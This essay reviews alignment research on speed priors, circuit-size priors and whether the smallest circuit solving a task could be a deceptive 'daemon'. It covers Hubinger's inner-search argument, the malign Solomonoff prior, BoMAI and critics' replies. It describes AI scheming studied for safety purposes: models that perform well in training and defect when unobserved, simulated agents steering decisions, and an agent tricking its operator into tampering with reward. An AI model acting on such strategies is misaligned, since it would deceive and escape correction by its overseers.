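weight of a circuit with s gates = 2^(−s) / N(s)

The shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one. Other shares would work too, and the choice makes little difference because N(s) grows so quickly. With 20 inputs and 100 gates, specifying each gate takes up to log₂(16 × 120²) ≈ 17.8 bits, or nearly 1,800 bits for the whole circuit. The prior is therefore close to a length prior in which the "program" is a list of gates.

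Hubinger argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that circuit size is attractive because a gate count already includes both program length and running time, so there is no need to choose how much weight to give each. He sees no strong reason to think the resulting balance would or wouldn't rule out deceptive programs.

Circuit size penalizes computation far more heavily than Schmidhuber's prior does. Doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its Kt complexity but can double the size of its circuit. If we count one step per cell update, the 3,072 updates of rule 30 add about 12 bits to the simulator's Kt complexity. Specifying the 15,360 gates of the unrolled circuit at 32 bits each takes about 490,000 bits.

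### Lookup tables, unrolled loops and general rules

A smaller version of the task shows how the measures conflict. A ring of 20 cells is updated by rule 30 for 48 rounds, and the output is the final value of one cell. There are about a million possible starting rows. The table compares three ways of getting the answer.

| Program | Length | Running time | Circuit size | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
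| Lookup table with all the answers | More than a million bits | About 20 steps | Tens of thousands to millions of gates | About 40 |
| Unrolled loop | 960 cell updates written out | 960 cell updates | At most 4,800 gates | 192 |
| General rule with a loop | One cell update and a loop | 960 cell updates, plus counting | At most 4,800 gates once unrolled | 192 |

The lookup table is fastest on a *Turing machine*, a simple formal computer that follows a finite list of instructions and reads one symbol at a time. The machine can store the table in its instructions, with each bit it reads selecting a branch, so it reaches the answer after 20 bits. The list of instructions is enormous, but its length doesn't add to the running time. Hubinger points out that a strong enough penalty on running time therefore favours the table.

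Storing the table in a circuit takes gates. The lecture notes *Circuits and Turing Machines* from the University of Washington build the circuit recursively, with one subcircuit for the half of the table where the first bit is 0 and another for the half where it is 1. The first bit then selects which output to use. The size roughly doubles with each extra input bit and stays below 10 × 2^n for n input bits. More efficient constructions come closer to 2^n/n, but a typical table still needs exponentially many gates. A circuit that saved more gates by using the regularities of rule 30 would no longer be a lookup table.

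The effect of penalising depth is less clear. Hubinger claimed that a strong penalty on depth would also favour a lookup table. It does in the example, where the table has depth 40 and the real rule has depth 192. A commenter on his post objected that the depth of a general table grows with its size, so a depth penalty favours the real rule whenever that rule is shallow. For instance, if the task were to output the last input bit, the rule's circuit would need no gates. Hubinger replied that realistic tasks are unlikely to be that shallow.

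A counting argument supports part of the objection. Other lecture notes from the University of Washington prove that any function with a circuit of depth d needs at most 2^(d+1) − 1 gates. Nearly all functions of 20 bits need more than 20,000 gates, so nearly all need a depth of at least 14, and each extra input bit adds about one to that depth. A table of arbitrary answers for every possible million-bit image would therefore need a depth of nearly a million.

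A learner only has to fit its training examples, and a circuit that looks them up in a table can be shallow. For each stored example, a tree of AND gates can check whether the input matches it, and a tree of OR gates can combine the results. With 25,000 stored images of a million bits each, the depth is at most about 36, while the size is about 25 billion gates. Penalising depth alone could therefore favour memorising the training set, even on a task where penalising size would rule it out.

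The same commenter proposed a prior that also penalizes wires. Gates and wires take up space, and signals take time to travel along wires. In three dimensions, the volume a signal can reach in time t grows as t³, so larger tables take longer to read. Reaching any entry in a table of a million entries takes on the order of 100 units of time.

Neither circuit size nor circuit depth can favour the general rule over the unrolled loop, because the rule and the loop are the same circuit at a fixed input length. This can lead to errors when later inputs need more repetitions than the training examples did. Suppose the input also specifies the number of rounds to run, up to 48, but no training example specifies more than ten. A ten-round circuit fits the training examples with about a fifth of the gates of the 48-round circuit, but gives wrong answers when the input specifies more than ten rounds.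 A short program with a loop has no such limit, and adding one would make the program longer.

### The bouncing spheres

Hubinger's main example of this kind of failure is a set of perfect spheres bouncing inside a cube. The learner has to predict their motion, and during training most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. A length prior favours a rule that handles collisions between any two spheres, since restricting the rule to neighbours takes extra instructions. A strong penalty on computation favours a rule that checks only neighbours, which predicts accurately in training but fails once the spheres mix.

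With 1,000 spheres, a program that checks every pair for collisions must check 499,500 pairs at each moment. If each sphere has ten neighbours, a program that checks only neighbouring pairs checks 5,000, about a hundredth as many. In a circuit, this shortcut saves about 99 per cent of the gates that check for collisions. Under S_Kt, the variant of the speed prior that counts program length once, a hundredfold speedup offsets only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of extra length. For S_Kt to favour the shortcut, the instructions that pick out the neighbours would have to fit in fewer than seven bits, which is unlikely. The example is therefore a strong objection to circuit size but a weak one to the milder speed priors.

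Hubinger also gives a defence of circuit size. The smaller circuit would still predict collisions correctly at new positions within each neighbourhood, so it has learned more than a list of cases. It can ignore distant pairs and still fit the training data only because those data include too little mixing.

### What a small circuit guarantees on new inputs

The counting formula also gives a guarantee about generalisation, using a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s. Suppose a learner considers N circuits and finds one that fits m randomly drawn examples. Call a circuit bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad circuit fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that any bad circuit among the N fits all the examples is therefore below N × e^(−εm).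 To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

For circuits with 100 gates and 20 input bits, the natural logarithm of N, the number of possible circuits, is at most 100 × ln(16 × 120²) + ln 100, or about 1,240. If the learner is allowed 5 per cent error and a 1 per cent chance of failure, it needs at most (1,240 + ln 100) / 0.05, or about 25,000, examples. It therefore needs to see at most one in 40 of the roughly one million possible inputs.

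If the learner instead considers every function of 20 bits, ln N rises to about 727,000 and the formula requires 14.5 million examples. This is many times the number of possible inputs, so the guarantee is useless for a learner that could learn any lookup table.

The guarantee holds only if some circuit of at most 100 gates fits the data and the learner finds such a circuit, which can be very hard. The examples must also be independent draws from some distribution, and the 5 per cent limit applies only to new inputs from that distribution. A circuit that checks only neighbouring spheres can satisfy the guarantee perfectly, because mixed spheres never appear in that distribution.

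Even on that distribution, 5 per cent is a large allowance for error. If all 20-bit inputs are equally likely, a circuit can be wrong on 52,000 of them and still count as good. A deceptive program that behaved badly on one input in a million would pass easily.

The bound also does not show that simple explanations are more likely to be true, because it depends on the number of circuits, not their size. Any other list of about 2^1,790 functions, fixed before seeing the data, would give the same guarantee, even if every function on it needed 50,000 gates. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the common view that such results prove Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* likewise attributes the guarantee to restricting which hypotheses the learner may consider. Restricting the learner to small circuits is useful only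 if small circuits can perform the tasks we care about.

### Other uses of "minimal circuit" and "speed prior"

Complexity theorists call a circuit minimal if no smaller circuit gives the same output on every input. Christiano asks about the smallest circuit that solves a task well enough. This circuit may make some errors, so it can be much smaller than the minimal circuit for the exact function. One example is the rule that ignores distant pairs of spheres.

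Researchers who reverse-engineer trained networks use "circuit" differently, to mean a part of a network that carries out a particular task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define it as a subset of the connections between a language model's main components, each of which performs a great deal of arithmetic. They call a circuit minimal if removing any one connection would significantly change its performance.

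One study tested six circuits from earlier research for minimality, meaning that no single connection is superfluous. Both of the circuits that people had built into a model by hand passed, as did two of the four that researchers had found in trained models. The other two had unnecessary connections. Even when a circuit passes, a completely different one might do the same task with far fewer operations, so these results don't show whether training favours small circuits.

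"Speed prior" originally meant Schmidhuber's formula, but alignment researchers often use it for any prior that penalizes computation. Hubinger's list of such priors includes combinations of circuit size and depth, and combinations of program length with either the longest or the average running time. One commenter on his post thought it nonstandard to count circuit size as a measure of speed. Widening a network's layers adds gates, but the network takes about as long to run on parallel hardware because its depth stays the same.

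## Can the smallest circuit that solves a task pursue a goal of its own?

Christiano's question about circuits grew out of his worry that the short programs favoured by Solomonoff's prior might contain agents. In *Open question* he suspected that selecting only for computational efficiency would remove the problem, and asking about the smallest circuit made that idea precise enough to test.

### Agents inside Solomonoff's prior

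Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out Christiano's argument with an example. Suppose we use the prior to predict what a certain person will type next. One program that fits simulates the Earth. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the typing. The second program does vastly more work, but it may be shorter, because the starting conditions of the universe may be simpler than those of the Earth. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. This third kind could gain a lot of weight as follows:

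1. A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws.
2. If it runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve there and come to control much of that universe.
3. They may work out that their universe is simple enough to have weight in Solomonoff's prior, and that people elsewhere might use the prior to make important decisions.
4. They simulate those people and work out what data they will feed into the prior.
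5. They arrange some easily located part of their own universe so that it spells out the data. The program "run this universe and read off that part" now predicts correctly, and gains weight at the expense of programs that don't.
6. When an important decision comes up, they change the next few bits to influence it.

Xu guesses that a program for such a universe might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. He bases this on the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, but says he is not an expert on how small a starting pattern could give rise to intelligent life. Another rough guess is that any program that fits all the data behind an important decision would need at least a million bytes, so the simple universe would take up very little of it.

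Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that simply goes on predicting, because it contains no instruction to switch. The inhabitants of the universe it simulates decide to switch, and their decision follows from that universe's laws. Because a length prior penalizes only program length, reasoning that arises while the program runs carries no penalty.

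The argument is disputed. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic objects that the inhabitants can't find out which part of their universe the program reads, so they can't control its output. Christiano answers that they could write to many likely places at once, and that an honest program has a similar handicap because it must specify which camera on which planet recorded the data. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but thinks it assumes a lot. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and offer plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants must care very much about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

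### What charging for computation changes

Steps 2 to 5 take an enormous amount of computation, which Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalise. A prior that does penalise computation counts everything the program must compute before its first useful prediction, including the evolution of life and the simulation of other civilisations.

How much this helps depends on how heavily the prior penalizes running time relative to program length. Suppose the simulated universe has to run for 2^400 steps, or about 10^120. Under S_Kt, the penalty equals that for 400 extra bits of program, or 50 bytes, which is little compared with Xu's million. Under Schmidhuber's original prior, it equals that for only 200 bits. Xu says only that a speed prior might reduce the problem, since a universe whose inhabitants evolve and think quickly could still dominate. A circuit that carried out all 2^400 steps would need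 at least 2^400 gates, so penalizing circuit size is a much stronger defence against this particular danger.

A reviewer of Xu's post doubts that any such penalty fixes the underlying problem. The reviewer argues that a powerful enough learner could conclude that it is probably in a simulation without anyone running the other universe in full, by reasoning in outline about which simple universes contain simulators and what those simulators want. Matolcsi (2024) likewise treats the worry about Solomonoff's prior as a special case of a simpler argument about simulations. The other universe's inhabitants would still need to understand the prior's users with less computation than the users devote to the prior. A participant in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* doubts that this is possible, while another replies that algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ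 greatly in efficiency.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) included a penalty on computation in the design of a complete agent, BoMAI. They penalize memory use instead of time, and they aim to exclude a narrower class of predictors. BoMAI works in a sealed room with a human operator. It chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens, so gaining power outside the room can't increase that reward.

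The agent still has to learn how its world works, and it could learn a harmful model that fits all its data. In one such model, the reward is whatever number the computer has stored in its memory. An agent that planned with this model might trick the operator into starting some process outside that tampers with the memory. The prior therefore gives each model a weight proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

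where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode. If β is one half, every extra cell halves the weight. Between episodes, memory is free. A harmful model has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, while a harmless one can leave that until the episode is over.

Cohen and his co-authors prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches one. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, they report that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which supports the assumption only in a general way. Their design is far too slow to run, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) says that only informal claims can be made about the agent's behaviour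 before it has almost certainly become safe. The memory penalty also doesn't exclude simulated beings as such, since a model could run their whole universe between episodes.

### The deletion argument

Christiano called a program with its own goals a "daemon". The term refers to an optimiser that arises inside another process of optimisation. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* gives humans as an example, because natural selection optimised for reproduction and produced creatures that pursue much else. One circuit Christiano asked about was the smallest that predicts his own behaviour to some level of accuracy. He suspected that a minimal circuit can't be a daemon, for this reason:

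1. The circuit contains an agent that considers whether performing well would serve its goal.
2. This reasoning takes gates.
3. In training, the answer is always yes.
4. Replacing the reasoning with a fixed "yes" leaves the performance unchanged and makes the circuit smaller.

Suppose a deceptive circuit has a million gates, 10,000 of which only decide whether to cooperate. Their output is a single wire, which carries a 1 throughout training. We can fix that wire at 1 and remove the 10,000 gates without changing the training performance. The original circuit was therefore not the smallest, and the smaller one can no longer decide to perform badly.

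The same deletion fails for the short program that simulates a universe. The inhabitants' reasoning is not written in the program, and instructions to find it and skip it would make the program longer. In a circuit, however, every gate used for that reasoning adds to the circuit's size.

The argument also doesn't require proving a minimum circuit size for any task, which matters because, as the previous section explained, nobody knows how to prove that most specific tasks need large circuits. It only has to show that for each deceptive circuit, a smaller honest one solves the same task.

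Step 4 can be proved in the simplest case. If a gate gives the same output on every input used to score the circuit, we can replace it with a constant without changing the score, so if constants don't count toward the circuit's size, a minimal circuit contains no such gate. But an agent's decision could be a pattern across hundreds of wires, each of which changes from input to input, and then there is no single gate to replace with a constant.

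Steps 1 and 2 assume that the reasoning about *whether* to perform well is separate from the reasoning about *how*. If one planner handles both at once, there may be very little to delete. Sharing a planner is harder in a circuit than in a program. A program can call the same planner twice by adding only a few bits, but a circuit needs separate gates for the second call.

Step 3 is true of a deceptive program almost by definition, but the program's reasoning may produce more than a yes. An agent might work out, separately for each input, which answer its developers would reward. That answer varies with the input, so no constant can replace it. Christiano's second version of the intuition fits this case better. If the agent solves the problem, then the part of its circuit that does so is a smaller circuit that we could use alone.

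Jessica Taylor had explored this idea for ideal reasoners in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), where she suggests that such a reasoner might learn every logical fact that its subagents compute, and so know everything they know. The main exception would be facts that are most efficiently discovered by simulating agents with different values, if the reasoner can't absorb what those agents learn. Later that month, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, she concluded that the most efficient agents will contain daemons after all and use some of their resources to defend against them. If she is right, the useful work cannot always be separated efficiently from the agent that does it.

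### Why a proof is hard

The natural way to prove Christiano's conjecture would be to give a recipe for turning any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one that solves the problem. Christiano points out that an efficient recipe can't exist if the daemon is *cryptographically obfuscated*. Obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that its outputs stay the same but nobody with realistic computing power can work out how it produces them. The recipe would have to find the agent's reasoning inside such a circuit, which obfuscation prevents.

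A commenter replied that the recipe needn't be efficient, because the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. That is correct, and Christiano's obstacle does not show that the conjecture is false. We could in principle try every smaller circuit, though there are too many to try in practice. But being able to search for a smaller circuit doesn't prove that the search would succeed. A proof would need a general reason why a smaller circuit must exist, and Christiano thought the obstacle ruled out most of the obvious strategies for finding such a reason.

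### Upstream and downstream goals

Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, raised a different problem, based on human evolution. Humans with the single goal of leaving as many descendants as possible would have lacked the computing power to work out how to achieve it. Humans instead evolved to want things that usually led to descendants, such as tasty food and friends. Dai suggested that a minimal circuit built to reproduce as well as humans do would use the same shortcut. It would pursue food and friends directly, even in a new environment where they no longer led to descendants.

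Christiano agreed that this was important and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An *upstream daemon* pursues something that causes good performance in training, just as eating well leads to having descendants. A *downstream daemon*, the kind that includes deceptive programs, pursues something that good performance helps it obtain. For example, a program whose goal is to survive might perform well because programs that perform badly get replaced.

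The deletion argument applies only to downstream daemons. A creature that simply wants food doesn't reason about whether to reproduce, so it has no such reasoning to delete. Penalizing computation may even favour upstream goals, because pursuing food directly takes fewer gates than working out each time how food leads to descendants.

Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones but easier to deal with, because developers can test a system in a broad range of situations and look for cases where its goal conflicts with theirs. A downstream daemon would look for the first chance to defect that its developers wouldn't notice, so broader testing may reveal nothing. Dai was less reassured, because developers might find a failure and not know how to fix it, and less careful projects could overtake them in the meantime.

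Christiano also doubted that the distinction is clean. He said people usually describe daemons as starting with upstream goals and becoming downstream daemons as they grow more capable. If that happens, a proof that covers only downstream daemons gives little assurance about a system that keeps learning after training.

### Tasks that already contain an agent

Several commenters proposed tasks whose smallest circuit would contain an agent. One is a series of games in which we train a circuit to predict our opponent's moves. The opponent knows that the later games will be different, so in the training games it imitates a player that chooses strategies to lure us into replies that are easy to beat. The smallest accurate predictor reproduces that player. We win the training games by relying on the predictions, but lose the later ones. The opponent causes this failure through the training data,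 and would do so whether we preferred small circuits or large ones.

Another task is to simulate any computer program. The input describes the program, and the circuit must output the first several steps of its run. If the input describes a program that simulates a human mind, even the smallest circuit for this task will run an agent with goals. The answer is then trivially yes if a daemon is just any agent that a circuit contains. But this agent comes from the input, and the circuit still gives the correct output.

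A third counterexample uses Christiano's own example of predicting what he would say. Suppose each input also states how many steps he gets to think, up to ten. A circuit could chain ten copies of a one-step simulator and add a selector that picks out his answer after the stated number of steps. A circuit that omits the selector and always reads the last copy uses fewer gates. It passes training if the simulated Christiano repeats his answer through any leftover steps. On an input that he recognises as not coming from training, he could use the leftover steps to pursue some other aim.

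One reply was that if his answer never changes, a circuit with a single copy of the simulator would be even smaller. That works only if one step is always enough. If some training inputs need all ten steps, the circuit needs the whole chain of copies, and inputs that need fewer steps leave some steps unused.

This is the most troubling of the three cases for the deletion argument, because the preference for small circuits causes part of the problem. The selector would have cut off the simulated Christiano, but minimisation removes the selector because it makes no difference in training. Deletion can therefore remove a safeguard as well as a motive. It might also remove the simulated Christiano's check on whether an input could come from training, since every training input passes. But if the simulation is a neural network, the check may not be a separate part that can be removed.

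Christiano responded to such cases by saying that any theorem would have to assume a "generic" problem, meaning one with no goal-directed agent built into it. This restriction excludes all three counterexamples, because the opponent, the simulated mind and Christiano himself are all part of the tasks they appear in. It also excludes his original example of predicting his own behaviour, and it seems to exclude predicting human-written text, which is how developers train language models. Nobody in the exchange defined "generic" exactly.

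"Daemon" was no easier to define. One commenter considered calling a circuit a daemon if it optimises more than its task requires, but gave a counterexample in which a circuit is trained to imitate a strong chess player who sometimes blunders at random. Memorising the blunders would take extra gates, so the smallest circuit that imitates the player well enough leaves them out and plays better than the player. It would count as a daemon under this definition, although it has no hidden aim. Christiano didn't expect a clean definition to come before a proof, and thought it was often better to choose definitions that make a theorem provable.

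Christiano thought the question was good practice for harder ones because people have unusually strong intuitions about it. He would have been even more interested in a proof that minimal circuits can be daemons than in a proof that they can't. He would also have welcomed a precise account of what makes daemons likely, if it clearly didn't apply to minimal circuits. By contrast, he told a commenter that a simplicity prior clearly leads to daemons in the limit. In 2019 Hubinger argued that even a minimal circuit can end up deceptive, by running an inner search that finds a deceptive program. Christiano called the argument reasonably convincing.

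## The argument that smallest circuits can be deceptive

The deletion argument assumes that an agent's reasoning about whether to cooperate takes up gates that we could remove. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a circuit in which no gates are dedicated to this reasoning. Given a task, the circuit searches for a *policy* (a rule for choosing what to do in each situation) and then runs the one it finds. If that policy is deceptive, the circuit behaves deceptively, even though none of its gates are specific to deception.

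Hubinger's result is conditional on two premises:

- For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well enough works by inner search, meaning that it searches for a policy each time it runs.
- On at least one of those tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

If both are true, there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. Hubinger uses "deceptive" broadly, for any behaviour that generalises in a way that causes a harmful failure. In the formal argument, it is a yes-or-no test applied to a policy in a given state.

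### Joining many tasks into one

Christiano asked about the smallest circuit for one task, so Hubinger needs a way to get from a set of tasks to a single task. He treats each task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a collection of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving to other states, and a reward for each step. He then combines them:

1. Put the states of all the tasks into one collection, labelled so that no two tasks share a state.
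2. Begin by picking a task at random, and then one of that task's starting states.
3. Keep each task's own actions, probabilities and rewards.
4. Allow no moves between the states of different tasks.

Each run of the combined task is therefore a full run of one of the original tasks. Suppose a circuit scores 0.96, 0.90 and 0.84 on three tasks, an average of 0.90. The combined task starts in each of the three with probability one third, so the circuit's expected score on it is also 0.90. These two scores are equal for every circuit, so the smallest circuit that reaches a required average on the set is also the smallest that reaches the same expected score on the combined task. If that circuit runs a deceptive policy on one of the three tasks, it also does so whenever the combined task starts in that one.

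One commenter pointed out that this proof uses no property of deception, so it would still work if we replaced "is deceptive" with "turns left at the first junction". It also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. The converse is trivial, because a set can contain just one task. The question of whether minimal circuits can be deceptive therefore has the same answer for sets of tasks as for single tasks, and the proof alone doesn't make either answer more likely.

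Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made much more general. He had described inner search because it gives a plausible reason to expect the set to contain a deceptive policy. The case for deceptive minimal circuits therefore depends on the two premises.

### A fast search need not find a fast program

Even if the fastest program for a task is always honest, a circuit that searches may not find that program. Suppose the circuit tests 1,000 candidate policies on 100 training examples each, then runs the best one on a new input. That takes 100,001 policy runs, and only the last one produces the answer. Testing one more candidate to look for a faster policy adds 100 runs and can save at most the computation used in the final run.

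A penalty on total computation favours candidates that take little computation on average, since the circuit has to run all of them. But it does little to favour searching for the fastest policy that works. The circuit incurs a smaller penalty if it stops at the first adequate policy, which will be one that is easy to reach.

Policies that are easy to reach are often simple, as in FAST, the search method behind Schmidhuber's speed prior. Suppose two policies solve a task. One is 50 bits long and takes 10,000 steps, and the other is 80 bits long and takes 100 steps. FAST finishes running the shorter policy in phase 64 and the faster one in phase 87. Since each phase takes at least twice as long as the one before, reaching the faster policy would take over eight million times as long. A search that stops at the first success therefore returns the short, slow policy.

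A minimal circuit would not run FAST itself, because without loops it would need gates for every step. Hubinger is more tentative about practical learning methods. He suggests that if simple patterns generate most real-world data, a fast learning method has to favour simple models to some extent. The inner search could then reintroduce the danger that Christiano saw in length priors.

The deletion argument doesn't work against such a circuit. The circuit needs general-purpose gates that can run whatever policy the search returns. If these gates can carry out up to 10,000 steps, a policy that needs only 100 leaves most of the gates idle without making the circuit any smaller. And if a deceptive policy spends some of its steps deciding whether to cooperate, we can't delete the gates that carry out those steps, because other policies use those gates for useful work.

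### Would the smallest circuit search at all?

Instead of searching, a circuit could store a finished policy for every task. Hubinger accepts that a minimal circuit would probably look like a lookup table when there are few tasks. But the table grows with each new task, while a learner can stay the same size. If a learner needs 10^9 gates and each stored policy needs 10^5, storing policies takes fewer gates below 10^4 tasks, and the learner takes fewer above that.

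Stored policies can also share parts. If 90,000 of each policy's 100,000 gates are common to all the policies, the circuit needs those 90,000 only once, and each task adds 10,000 more.

| Number of tasks | Separate stored policies | Stored policies with shared parts | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^8 gates | about 10^7 gates | 10^9 gates |
| 10,000 | 10^9 gates | about 10^8 gates | 10^9 gates |
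| 100,000 | 10^10 gates | about 10^9 gates | 10^9 gates |
| 1,000,000 | 10^11 gates | about 10^10 gates | 10^9 gates |

In this invented example, sharing raises the break-even point from 10,000 tasks to about 100,000, and policies with more in common would raise it further. Hubinger's reply to the lookup-table objection is therefore sound only when there are many tasks and they differ in ways that shared parts cannot capture compactly.

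In his own example, the circuit must classify an image according to a set of training data that comes with it. Each training set defines a different task, and there are far too many possible sets for any circuit to store a classifier for each one. He finds it plausible that the fastest way to do all these tasks is some form of machine learning, since that is how people do them.

A commenter disagreed with this reasoning. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster if somebody could find it. A circuit counts as minimal however hard it is to find. The commenter argued that if minimisation removes the unnecessary computation involved in deception, it should also replace an unnecessary search with its result.

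Hubinger replied that a table would not score best under a measure that counts circuit width as well as depth. Even if only speed mattered, he thought a direct solution unlikely for the problem of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function (one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl). For a large enough collection of such functions, he expected something like gradient descent to be faster than looking up the answers. The commenter accepted that a table would fail on an infinite collection, but still expected the fastest program to combine very good rules of thumb that solve each problem directly.

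The convex example doesn't fully support Hubinger's premise. For some convex functions, a formula gives the answer without any search. For example, the lowest point of ax² + bx + c is at x = −b/(2a) when a is positive. More importantly, a search for a function's lowest point returns a number, which can't have a goal, whereas Hubinger's premise requires a search that returns a policy complex enough to be deceptive.

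Such a search takes many gates in a circuit. A learner with 10^9 gates could run a 10^5-gate policy at most 10^4 times, even if running a policy required no gates beyond the policy's own. If it tested each candidate on 100 training examples, it could test only 100 candidates. If these came from a fixed list, choosing among them would supply fewer than seven bits of information, and the rest of the policy would have to come from the circuit's wiring. A learner that improves a candidate step by step, as gradient descent does, could extract much more information from each test. The premise is therefore more plausible for efficient learning methods than for blind trial and error.

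Hubinger's counterexample also needs a circuit that creates the deceptive policy by searching as it runs. If the circuit instead stored the results of a search, any deceptive policy among them would have its own gates, and the deletion argument, if it is sound, would show that a smaller honest circuit exists.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that incentives like a speed prior discourage inner search, since generating and comparing options takes longer than reading an answer from a table. A strong penalty on running time or depth therefore works against his premise. A penalty on circuit size counts both the table's stored answers and the steps of the search, so which is smaller depends on the tasks.

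### Search inside neural networks

Vendrov (2022) makes a similar objection about neural networks in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training would favour inner search because search can compress a complicated policy. The network needs to encode only a goal and a way of finding good actions, not the right action in every situation. Vendrov accepts that this shortens the program, but says it saves nothing under a fixed limit on computation. He gives the example of a network limited to 50 consecutive steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation this network uses to compare options is unavailable for running a better policy.

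Vendrov expects gradient descent to produce something more like a collection of rules of thumb. He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes, where searching may be unavoidable. His argument also allows for networks that pursue goals without searching. A thermostat, for example, acts on the difference between the current temperature and a target without evaluating alternatives. A sophisticated controller of this kind could still be dangerous.

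Part of the dispute is over the word "search". Vendrov uses it to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. One commenter uses it to mean any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. An expert who thinks about subproblems and analogies, and considers only a few complete solutions, searches in the commenter's sense but hardly at all in Vendrov's.

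Hubinger's argument requires only the broader sense. The circuit must work out a policy as it runs and then follow it, but it need not consider many alternatives. Evidence that networks rarely compare thousands of options would therefore not refute his premise, though it would make some versions of it less likely.

Vendrov considers his argument mostly separate from Hubinger's proof. He disputes that search is the cheapest method on modern tasks and architectures, but he doesn't dispute what Hubinger concludes from that premise. He also notes that gradient descent doesn't minimise circuit size, since the amount of computation is fixed in advance. Vendrov's argument is about what training will usually produce. Hubinger asks whether a penalty on computation could completely rule out deception, and search could prevent that guarantee even if it were rare in practice.

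### Would the search find a deceptive policy?

To support his other premise, Hubinger argues that many short programs are powerful optimisers with very simple goals, and that the simplest program that solves a sufficiently complex task is likely to be one of them. Few simple goals match what the developers want, but many of these optimisers could still gain something by performing well and getting selected, such as a chance to defect later. He concludes that the simplest solution to such a task is unlikely to be aligned, but warns that this doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems.

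The argument is weakest for the tasks where inner search is most plausible. There is no obvious reason why a small image classifier learned from 100 photographs would have a goal that extends beyond the next image, so it seems unlikely to meet the three conditions for deception that Hubinger and colleagues set out. A policy for running a company over several years might meet them, but it is much less clear that the smallest circuit would learn such a policy from scratch on every run.

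Hubinger solves this by putting both sorts of task in the same set. Many ordinary learning tasks make it worthwhile for the circuit to contain a learner, and we then add one task on which that learner produces a deceptive policy. Because the circuit already contains the learner, using it for the added task may require no more gates.

However, adding the task can change which circuit is smallest. The learner may be too small to find or run a policy for the harder task, and enlarging it may take more gates than building a separate solution. If the circuit only has to reach an average score, the smallest one might also fail the added task, since failing one of 100,000 equally likely tasks lowers the average by at most 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The premises must therefore hold for the set that includes the dangerous task.

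Nobody has presented a natural set of tasks and proved that its minimal circuit meets both premises. Hubinger argues that this situation is still realistic, because any sufficiently diverse environment may include tasks that reward learning. He cites work by Ortega and colleagues (2019) on what they call spontaneous meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn from a task that wasn't designed to teach this. A commenter objected that their proof concerns the equivalence of different sources of training data and does not show that the trained model searches. Hubinger accepted this description of the proof, but said Ortega and colleagues were making the broader point that a model can learn a learning algorithm without being explicitly trained to do so. That makes some form of inner learning plausible but doesn't show that it would produce deceptive policies.

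### Passing the guarantee on to inner searches

Hubinger argues that the problem arises because we select the outer circuit for being small, but nothing makes that circuit select small circuits in turn. He calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". A solution would be a training method that produces models which use the same method whenever they train something themselves. Without such a method, he concludes, a penalty on computation can't fully solve deception, though it might still be part of a solution.

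In 2021 Christiano suggested that the people who evaluate a model might supply the missing incentive. He distinguished two possible sources of deception. The search for a minimal circuit might itself create deception, or it might be safe but find a circuit that runs some other, unsafe search. If the search for small circuits is safe, developers could try to get the circuits it finds to use the same kind of search.

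He imagined a model M that developers have found by a safe search, and that has to forecast something years ahead. The evaluators can't wait to see whether the forecast is correct, so they judge it by how M produced it:

1. M runs an unsafe inner search and finds a forecaster, X, that performs well on a small training set.
2. X makes a forecast, and M reports it.
3. M could instead have used a safe search to find a different forecaster, X*, that performs equally well on the same training set.
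4. Evaluators who know why safe search matters will trust X* more when the two forecasts differ.
5. Their ratings therefore reward M for using the safe search.

The proposal applies the developers' precautions inside the model. It requires a safe search that performs about as well as an unsafe one, because otherwise the performance M loses by using it might outweigh the benefit of the evaluators' trust. The evaluators must also be able to tell which search M used. Christiano's example was about giving honest answers in settings where no single mistake is disastrous. He said it was totally unclear whether a penalty resembling a speed prior could work recursively like this, but he found it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't discourage people from pursuing the approach.

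The following year James Lucassen, mentored by Hubinger, looked for a prior under which the best-scoring search would use that same prior to choose among its own candidates. Lucassen reported that roughly none of his attempts worked, though they showed where the difficulties lie.

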